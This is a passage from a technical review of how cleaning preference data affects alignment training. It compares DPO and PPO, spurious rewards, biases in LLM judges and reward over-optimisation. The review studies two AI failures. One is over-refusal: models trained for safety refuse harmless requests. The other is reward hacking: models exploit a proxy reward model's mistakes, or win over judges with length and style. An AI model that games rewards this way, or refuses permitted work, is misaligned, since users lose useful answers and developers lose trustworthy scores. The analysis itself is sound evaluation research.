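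Some pipelines use only the prompts from a preference dataset. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, takes prompts from Anthropic-HH for its reinforcement learning stage and scores the new responses with a ready-made reward model from Skywork. Correcting the labels in Anthropic-HH wouldn't affect that stage, but choosing different prompts could. When the prompts came from HelpSteer3, the reward model couldn't score the responses reliably, the reward rose slowly, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

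### Why cleaning may help one and not the other

In theory, purely random label errors should affect DPO and PPO in the same way. Suppose people judge response A better than response B 90% of the time, and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. A then wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, and the best-fitting margin falls from 2.2 to 1.0. The margin shrinks equally in PPO's reward model and in DPO's implicit reward, because both minimise the same loss. With unlimited pairs covering every possible response, cleaning the labels would therefore help DPO and PPO equally.

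Real datasets cover very few of the responses that a model could write. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the risk with three possible responses. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The only preference pair says that the first response beats the second. DPO can minimise its loss on this pair with a model that gives the first response 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9, because the loss doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the data. PPO can't reach this result, since its KL penalty would be infinite. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the penalty discourages such drift but doesn't rule it out. The example still shows why removing pairs can be riskier in DPO, because it leaves more responses unconstrained.

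Pairs of two bad responses also matter more in DPO than in PPO. If both responses are unsafe and the label favours the less harmful one, DPO may make that response more likely. The reward model used in PPO can learn from the same pair that one response is worse, and from other pairs that a safe response is better than both. PPO then doesn't push the language model towards either unsafe response.

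Xu and colleagues tested this kind of cleaning on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started from a 7B Llama 2 model with SFT on general instructions:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
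| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO after extra SFT, neither filter reported | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both scores. Dropping pairs in which both were safe made the model safer but much less helpful, probably because only these pairs had labels that rewarded helpfulness. The paper doesn't include a PPO run on filtered data, but filtering could have raised PPO's safety rate by at most 0.4 points. A method that raises the safety rate by 24 points under DPO might therefore look useless under PPO on the same dataset.

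The opposite can happen when labels share a bias. If annotators tend to favour confident answers, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and PPO searches for responses that score well. The final model may produce responses far more overconfident than any in the dataset. Removing the biased labels could help PPO more than DPO, which never searches for new responses.

### What a fair comparison has to match

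To test whether a curation method works under both DPO and PPO, researchers need to start both algorithms from the same SFT model and give them the same labelled pairs. They should train PPO's reward model on those pairs alone, because an existing reward model was trained on preference data that DPO doesn't receive. They should also use the same PPO prompts for every curated dataset, unless the curation method is meant to choose prompts.

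Computation is harder to match because PPO has to train a reward model and generate responses throughout training. In Li's study of post-training algorithms, one run of an online reinforcement learning algorithm on a 1.5B model took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO. Eight DPO runs, enough for a small search over settings, would fit in the same amount of computation. Researchers can report one comparison with a single run of each algorithm and another with equal computation, including tuning.

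### Comparing models at equal KL

Even with all this in place, one dataset may only move the model further from its starting point than another, so researchers need to compare scores at equal KL divergence. They can estimate the KL by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

over those samples. The responses have to come from the trained model. Averaging over the preference dataset's responses would measure something else.

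Researchers then need several points for each dataset, each scored by a gold reward model. The points can come from checkpoints saved during training or from runs with different values of β. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the trade-off between reward and KL as its main metric for comparing DPO with other algorithms that have the same KL-penalised objective.

When two models have moved different distances from their starting points, comparing their rewards depends on how reward grows with KL. A 2022 Anthropic study, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL. Suppose a model trained on curated data gains 2.0 points of reward at a KL of 25, while one trained on the full pool gains 1.5 at a KL of 9. If the square-root pattern holds, the gains are 0.4√KL and 0.5√KL.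 The curated model would then have gained only 1.2 points at a KL of 9, so the full pool gives more reward at the same KL.

The full pool may still not be the better choice for a developer, because its curve might flatten or fall before it reaches 2.0. Both curves therefore need to cover the same range. KL also adds up over tokens, so a model that writes longer answers can have a higher KL without changing much at any one token. A comparison at equal KL helps explain a gain, but the best score each dataset can reach also matters.

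### DPO and PPO with the same data

The clearest controlled comparison is still *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from 2024. It trained a 13B Tulu 2 model on five preference datasets with each algorithm, cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs, and its prompts came from the same dataset. These are the averages over the paper's six ability categories:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
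|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |

The five datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO. The best and worst are 6.3 points apart under either algorithm, while switching from DPO to PPO adds 0.7 points on average. This is good evidence that large differences between datasets carry over. It is weaker evidence that differences between curation methods do, because those are often a point or less. PPO's advantage over DPO varies by 1.1 points across the datasets, which is enough to reverse a gap of that size.

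The dataset and the algorithm interact more strongly in individual scores than in the averages. Nectar scores 1.2 points below UltraFeedback on truthfulness under DPO, but 11.4 points below under PPO. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO.

The paper also tested whether better reward models produce better final models. Training the 13B reward model on more datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the final model fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A curation method can therefore greatly improve a reward model's accuracy without improving the model that PPO produces.

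Xu and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed DPO. On Anthropic-HH with a 7B Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. But PPO's performance depended heavily on its implementation. On introductory programming problems, their basic version lowered a 34B Code Llama model's score from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0%, which on its own would suggest that PPO does harm. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%.

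The benefit also depended on model size. On the same problems, the improved PPO was 0.6 points below SFT at 7B, 2.7 above at 13B and 5.8 above at 34B. These tasks used test cases to check the programs and had no human labels to clean, so the results are better evidence about PPO than about curation.

More recent work found the opposite ranking. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained 2B Gemma models in more than 3,500 runs. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings. With a 7B judge, DPO beat the SFT model in 69% of comparisons on both Reddit summaries and Anthropic-HH, while PPO beat it in 58% and 59%, respectively.

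Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 papers. Like PPO, online DPO has the advantage of learning from the model's own responses. DPO also came closer to PPO on Anthropic-HH when Xu and colleagues let it learn from new responses over several rounds. Researchers therefore can't tell from a method's name alone whether a result on fixed pairs should carry over.

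Some algorithms also did well on only one task. IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, tied for second of 18 on summaries with a 69% win rate, but came 13th on Anthropic-HH with 51%. The two rankings still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.7, so a fairly high correlation can hide the failure of the method a developer would have picked. The judge was right only about 70% of the time and scored responses to 200 prompts, but a fall of 18 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

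### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

Li's March 2026 paper compares algorithms under one shared set of training settings in about 240 runs. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct in four sizes, trained on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested on 1,319 others. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers.

The eight algorithms fall into groups. SFT copies correct solutions. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO learn from preference data; KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, and SimPO does without a reference model. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are forms of GRPO, an online algorithm that generates several answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

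| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

Among the five algorithms that Li ran at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO goes from last to first and SFT from first to last. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.9. (CISPO did worse than SimPO at 1.5B, but there is no 7B run of it.)

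Much of SimPO's rise comes from the format of its answers, because the main scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, SimPO scores 81.0% at 7B and falls to fourth of the five, while DPO leads with 85.0%. The looser rule also makes errors, since SimPO's lower score means the rule sometimes picks out the wrong number. SFT still goes from first to last under the looser rule, so the ranking still changes with model size, though the correlation between the rankings is −0.3 instead of −0.9.

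Format distorts the 3B results even more. The untrained 3B model solves 10.7% of the problems under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one. SFT appears to improve the model under the strict rule, but under the looser one SFT, DPO and SimPO each lower its score by around 20 points.

The shared settings probably didn't suit SimPO. Its loss is

−log σ( β × (average log-probability per token of chosen − the same for rejected) − γ )

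where γ is a target margin. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the two averages would have to differ by 5 for a pair to reach the target. That would make the rejected response's tokens about 148 times less likely than the chosen one's. With ordinary differences of around 0.5 in either direction, correctly ranked pairs get a weight of 0.61 and wrongly ranked ones 0.63, so SimPO hardly concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

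The study's other large experiment compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B, with five seeds each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by only about one point, but the experiment can't support so small a figure. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test, and the best variant, ORPO, led by 4.1.

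Li also found that the algorithms' scores spanned 19 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder problems, and that the two rankings were uncorrelated. With 5,000 test problems, each MATH score has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the MATH ranking is mostly noise. This suggests that training on GSM8K hardly affected MATH scores, not that the best algorithm changed.

Li's study is also limited because all the models belong to one family, the 7B runs used LoRA while the main runs on smaller models didn't, and a seed-handling bug means each 7B score effectively comes from one seed. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, but format problems dominated at that size. The results are a reason not to assume that any ranking found at 1.5B will hold at 7B, but because Li varied the algorithm rather than the data, they don't show that rankings of curated datasets are equally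 unstable. PrefCleanBench's results suggest a similar problem for data, since its two best methods carried over less well to new base models than to new algorithms.

### Random rewards and the choice of base model

The most striking evidence that base models matter comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Normally the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They replaced this with weaker or meaningless rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems:

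| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Someone who tested a new reward-cleaning method on this model alone could have reported a gain of more than 20 points even if the method did nothing useful. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other models. The wrong and random rewards often helped other Qwen models, though small ones gained less from random rewards. These rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

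Their explanation starts with the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. This increase can explain at most about half of the gain, because if the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, using code every time would raise overall accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%.

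In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Training could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, both figures were zero. When they trained on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that part of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the chat format, because it scored much higher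 before training without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, and traces it to particular layers of the network.

Contamination alone doesn't explain other results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculates that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything. Chen, Li and colleagues think random rewards harm stronger models less because more of their answers are already right. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, so the match between model and task may also matter.

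*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) controlled for training data by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards. One gained more on average, so the difference must come from the checkpoints. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that the cause remains open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

Whichever explanation is right, researchers who study data curation need to run, on every base model, a control whose labels carry no information. In DPO, this could be the same pairs with the labels shuffled. If the model trained on shuffled labels improves almost as much as the one trained on curated data, the gain comes mostly from the base model or the training, not from better labels.

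### Why two models of one family aren't two tests

Shao and colleagues found that models of the same family usually responded in similar ways, and suggest that shared pretraining data is the reason. A test set that leaked into one Qwen model may well have leaked into other Qwen models. If a method works on one Qwen model, success on a second adds little evidence, because whatever made it work on the first was probably present in the second.

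A standard formula puts a number on this. If the effects of a method on n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, the models provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent tests. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth 2.5.

Models with different names and developers can share a pretrained model. For example, Tulu 2, Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 Chat all start from Llama 2. Researchers should therefore count model families by their pretrained model.

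Results can still differ between models in the same family. Wu and colleagues found that spurious rewards barely helped the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and OpenDataArena's dataset rankings for two generations of Qwen agreed closely only in mathematics. Failure on a second Qwen model therefore shows that a method is fragile even within one family, but success there is only weak evidence that it will work on Llama.

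The effect of a data choice can also depend on the model family. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's prompt set lowered the average score of a Llama 2 13B model by 0.4 points and that of a Llama 3 8B model by 6.9. The Llama 3 result comes from a single run and may reflect a training failure, but testing only Llama 2 would have made the change look harmless.

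### Designing a transfer test

A good transfer test tries every curated dataset with every combination of algorithm and model family. Three algorithms and three families give nine settings. Researchers could develop their methods with DPO and KTO on Llama and Qwen models, then fix all cut-offs and other choices before trying PPO or Google's Gemma models. PPO is a better final test than another relative of DPO because it uses preference pairs differently.

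Each combination of algorithm and base model needs the datasets from the methods under test, a random subset of the same size, and a copy of that subset with shuffled labels. For PPO, researchers should train a separate reward model on each dataset and use the same prompts in every run. If a method uses the base model to compute its scores, they should rerun its code unchanged on each model family.

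The following invented results show each method's gain over the random subset, in points. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking in that setting and the average ranking during development, counting the random subset as a fourth method:

| Setting | Stage | Method A | Method B | Method C | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama | Development | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
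| DPO, Qwen | Development | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| KTO, Llama | Development | 4 | 3 | 1 | |
| KTO, Qwen | Development | 5 | 2 | 2 | |
| PPO, Llama | Unseen algorithm | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| PPO, Qwen | Unseen algorithm | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| DPO, Gemma | Unseen family | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| KTO, Gemma | Unseen family | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| PPO, Gemma | Both unseen | −3 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Different summaries favour different methods:

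| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, development settings | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean, unseen settings | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean, all nine settings | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Standard deviation across settings | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Method A has the highest overall mean only because its developers chose it using results from four of the nine settings. Method B does better on average in the unseen settings and always gains at least 2 points. A is still the better choice for a developer who uses DPO on Llama, but B is better for one who doesn't know which model or algorithm they will use next.

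The standard deviation measures how strongly a method interacts with the setting. The table also shows why it is useful to test an unseen algorithm and an unseen model family together. Method A's gain is 5 points with DPO on Llama. It falls by 3 points when moving to PPO on Llama, and by 2 when moving to Gemma under DPO. If these losses added up, the gain with PPO on Gemma would be 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, but it is −3. Testing one change at a time would have missed the extra loss.

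The lowest of several noisy results will look bad even if the method works equally well in every setting. For example, if the true gain is 2 points in all nine settings and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the lowest measured gain will average about 0.5 points. Researchers should therefore repeat the worst setting with new seeds and report the new result alongside the original.

The full test compares three methods, a random subset and a shuffled copy of that subset. Running each of these five in nine settings with three seeds takes 135 training runs, plus the reward models for PPO. If that is too many, researchers can still test for an interaction in 60 runs by using only four settings, DPO and PPO on both Llama and Gemma. They can keep PPO and Gemma unseen by developing their methods with DPO on Llama alone.

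## How to score the trained models

A comparison of curation methods is only as good as the scores of the finished models. Researchers get these scores in four main ways, and a method can do well on each without improving alignment:

| Measure | What it detects | How a method can gain without better alignment |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Which answer a language model prefers on open-ended prompts | By making answers longer, more heavily formatted or closer to the judge's own style |
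| Gold reward model | Small average differences over thousands of answers, because scoring is cheap | By selecting pairs with a related reward model that makes the same mistakes |
| Tests with checkable answers | Correct facts, calculations and code | By keeping leaked test questions, or examples in the test's answer format |
| Human raters | What people prefer when they read the answers | By making answers sound confident where raters can't check the facts |

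These measures can rank models differently. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which have checkable answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, had a correlation of 0.81. Correlations between the two kinds of benchmark were only 0.40 to 0.68. Estimates from eight models are rough, but the pattern suggests that a method can make answers more popular without making them more correct.

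### The neutral point of the win-tie rate

PrefCleanBench's win-tie rate counts a tie as a success, so two equally good models score more than 50%. If a share t of comparisons are ties, equal models split the rest evenly, and each has a win-tie rate of

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

When 20% of comparisons are ties, two evenly matched models each have a win-tie rate of 0.60. A rate of 0.55 then means 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses, so the cleaned data produced the worse model.

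Yeh and Li treat a win-tie rate of 0.5 as the dividing line when they discuss base models. By that standard, 45 of the 52 results in their main table are improvements, yet only 22 have a higher average reward than no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods have win-tie rates of at least 0.58, but ten of them lowered the average reward. The 13 rates average 0.64. The table doesn't give the share of ties, but if 29% of comparisons were ties, methods with no overall effect would also score 0.64.

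The judging procedure probably produces many ties. GPT-4o scores both answers from 1 to 10, then scores them again in the opposite order, and each answer's final score is the average of the two. If it gives 8 to whichever answer comes first and 7 to the other, both average 7.5 and tie. Position bias in the judge can therefore raise every method's win-tie rate.

This helps to explain an odd result on PKU-SafeRLHF. Majority voting with flipping has a win-tie rate of 0.550, which looks like a small gain, but its average reward is 3.179, compared with 6.318 without cleaning. The share of wins minus the share of losses is 2 × 0.550 − 1 − t, or 0.10 − t, where t is the share of ties, so the model loses more often than it wins if more than 10% of comparisons are ties. Both alternative gold reward models also score it well below the uncleaned model. Flipping probably did harm here by both measures,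 though the size of the harm may differ between them.

Counting each tie as half a win keeps the neutral point at 0.5 regardless of how many ties there are. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately is even better. If only the win-tie rate is available, researchers can estimate the neutral point by training two models on the uncleaned data with different seeds and comparing them.

### When the curator and the scorer are related

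PrefCleanBench uses GPT-4o with the same prompt to clean data for two of the methods and to judge the finished models. If GPT-4o favours a certain kind of answer, it may keep the pairs that teach that kind of answer and then give the resulting model a higher score.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs, using the pair's two teachers as judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The leakage score is this percentage, averaged over the two judges.

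For students based on Mistral 7B, leakage was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The second figure doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair, because two judges with the same bias would also agree. Further experiments with the GPT-4o and Gemini students varied the link between teacher and judge:

| Link between teacher and judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the SFT answers | 23.6% |
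| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only chose between two answers for DPO | 5.2% |

Data cleaning most resembles the last case, because the cleaner chooses between existing answers rather than writing new ones. With an average win rate of 50%, leakage of 5.2% adds 2.6 points. That could change which of two closely matched methods scores higher, but it couldn't explain a large lead.

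In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o both cleaned data and judged the trained models, but its cleaning method had no visible advantage. By win-tie rate, removal with GPT-4o ranked fourth of the 13 methods on both UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, 11th on HelpSteer2 and 12th on Anthropic-HH. The main gold reward model ranked the method higher than GPT-4o did on three of the four datasets, the opposite of what leakage would produce. A small bias could still be present, since the method might have ranked lower with an unrelated judge.

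The overlap between the voting committee and the gold reward models is harder to see. It comes largely from a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork assembled from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and other public datasets. According to its model card, the main gold model, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, started from a Skywork reward model and was trained on both the Skywork pairs and HelpSteer2, one of the datasets being cleaned.

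At least three of the six voters also learned from these pairs. One is Skywork's own 27B model. Another is the *INF Outcome Reward Model* (Yang, Qu and Tan, 2024), for which GPT-4o graded the size of each preference. The third, which starts from Skywork's 27B model, is a version of QRM, the reward model from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024). Yeh and Li use another version of QRM, which Dorka trained on the Skywork pairs, as an alternative gold model.

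A fourth voter, GRM, probably belongs on this list, because the related model *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* was trained on the Skywork pairs. ArmoRM, another voter, was trained on versions or close relatives of all four datasets it was supposed to check. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) lists UltraFeedback, Anthropic-HH, a version of PKU-SafeRLHF and the original HelpSteer among ArmoRM's training data.

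If the Skywork pairs reflect a mistaken preference, the committee may remove pairs that contradict it, and the gold models may then give higher scores to the model trained on the remaining pairs. The evidence doesn't suggest that this created majority voting's lead. QRM, the gold model most closely related to a voter, is the least favourable to majority voting with removal. The third gold model, from *OffsetBias* (2024), ranks the method first on all four datasets, though its data is also one of Skywork's sources. GPT-4o gives the method win-tie rates of 0.65 to 0.77. The overlap may still have increased the lead, which researchers could test by rescoring the stored answers with a reward model trained on unrelated data.

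### Length, style and position

A judge can favour one method even if the curator and the judge are unrelated. For example, if a method tends to keep pairs in which the chosen response is longer, DPO makes the model's answers longer, and a judge biased towards length gives them higher scores.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for answer length. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the comparison model's. As a simplified example, suppose a model's quality contributes −0.4 to the prediction and its extra length contributes 0.8. The ordinary win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.8), or about 60%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4), or about 40%.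 The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

The length correction can fail when all of a model's answers are long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both short and long answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If training on a curated dataset makes every answer longer than the comparison model's, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. Researchers should therefore report the range of answer lengths alongside the win rate.

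PrefCleanBench does not correct for length. Yeh and Li prompt GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, and verbosity is one of the five attributes that the main gold model combines. They do limit answers to 256 new tokens, which restricts the advantage of length but may cut good answers short.

Length is only one part of style. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to score answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. Because each judge gave all its scores together, its overall impression may have influenced the style score. A second experiment, which altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell, is better evidence:

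| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

With such a judge, a method that removed factual errors from the training data might gain very little, while one that removed rude answers could gain a lot. The judge here was GPT-4o mini, however, and stronger models are much better at finding errors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the newest of them from March 2026. JudgeBench contains pairs with one objectively correct answer, so guessing would give 50%. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins differs from half:

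| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 3.8 |

GPT-4o, the judge in PrefCleanBench, ranks 18th of the 21 judges on JudgeBench but eighth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. It may be reasonably good at judging which chat answer people will like but poor at judging which is right. When Norman and colleagues repeated their test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts as before, despite their strong position bias. Repeating a judgement therefore doesn't reveal the bias, but swapping the order of the answers does.

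Norman and colleagues also warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the difference, because 85% agreement with two equally common labels gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. Reports of human agreement should state how they handle ties and give the actual figure. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against people on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts but report only a "high" kappa.

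Evidence on length bias in newer judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between a judge's verdict and the difference in answer length. But if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse, a judge biased towards length could still show no correlation. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) compared answers with longer versions that had the same meaning, which is a better test. Its judges, which evaluate images as well as text, were more vulnerable to length than to position.

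Formatting also still affects judges' scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 in five judges, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. Removing markdown from both models' answers before judging would show whether a method's gain depends on markdown.

### Reward over-optimisation

Training that exploits a reward model's mistakes can end in over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which a higher reward from that model, called the proxy, means a lower true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this by using a gold reward model in place of human annotators. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point, although the proxy reward continued to rise. For reinforcement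 learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward is:

| KL from the starting model | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 |

Two models can therefore have almost the same gold reward even though one could improve with more training and the other has already been trained too long. Researchers can also tell whether each model is before or past its peak gold reward from the checkpoints they score for a comparison at equal KL.

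The same formula fitted the DPO runs in the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, who used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Data curation can also over-optimise a reward model. If a researcher generates 200 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, some of the selected responses will be ones the reward model overrates. The trained model then learns to write responses with the same flaws. Scoring it with the reward model that chose the data would hide the problem, and so might scoring it with a closely related gold model. Researchers should use a gold model trained on different data from the reward model. When the gold model and the LLM judge disagree, researchers should have people compare a sample of the answers.

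### Separate scores for separate aims

PrefCleanBench's prompt asks GPT-4o for one score that covers harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail. A single score can hide large changes, as these invented percentages show:

| Training data | Helpful answers | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 70 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
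| Method A | 80 | 66 | 94 | 60 | 75 |
| Method B | 66 | 98 | 76 | 60 | 75 |

Method A might make a model more helpful but less safe, while method B makes it safer partly by making it refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refused every request would score 100% for safety but be useless. In the PPO and DPO experiments on SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful.

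PKU-SafeRLHF contains only harmful requests, so PrefCleanBench can't detect needless refusals on it. The large gain from majority voting with removal on this dataset may therefore reflect better answers, more refusals or both. The main gold model measures safety only indirectly, since none of its five attributes is harmlessness, although it picks the safer response in 91% of the safety pairs on RewardBench. Testing the same trained models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would help to explain the gain.

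General ability needs its own score because preference training can damage skills that the preference data doesn't cover. For example, training on Code-Preference-Pairs improved coding but lowered science scores. Tests with checkable answers work best for this, as long as researchers remove leaked questions and check whether a change in score comes only from the format of the answers.

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such tests in SOS-Bench, with separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They propose calling one model better aligned than another only if it scores higher on all three. This rule prevents a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. A developer can instead set limits beforehand, such as accepting a more helpful model only if its safety score falls by no more than one point. None of the three SOS-Bench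 scores measures needless refusal, so researchers would have to add a test for it.

### Testing a cleaner on known errors

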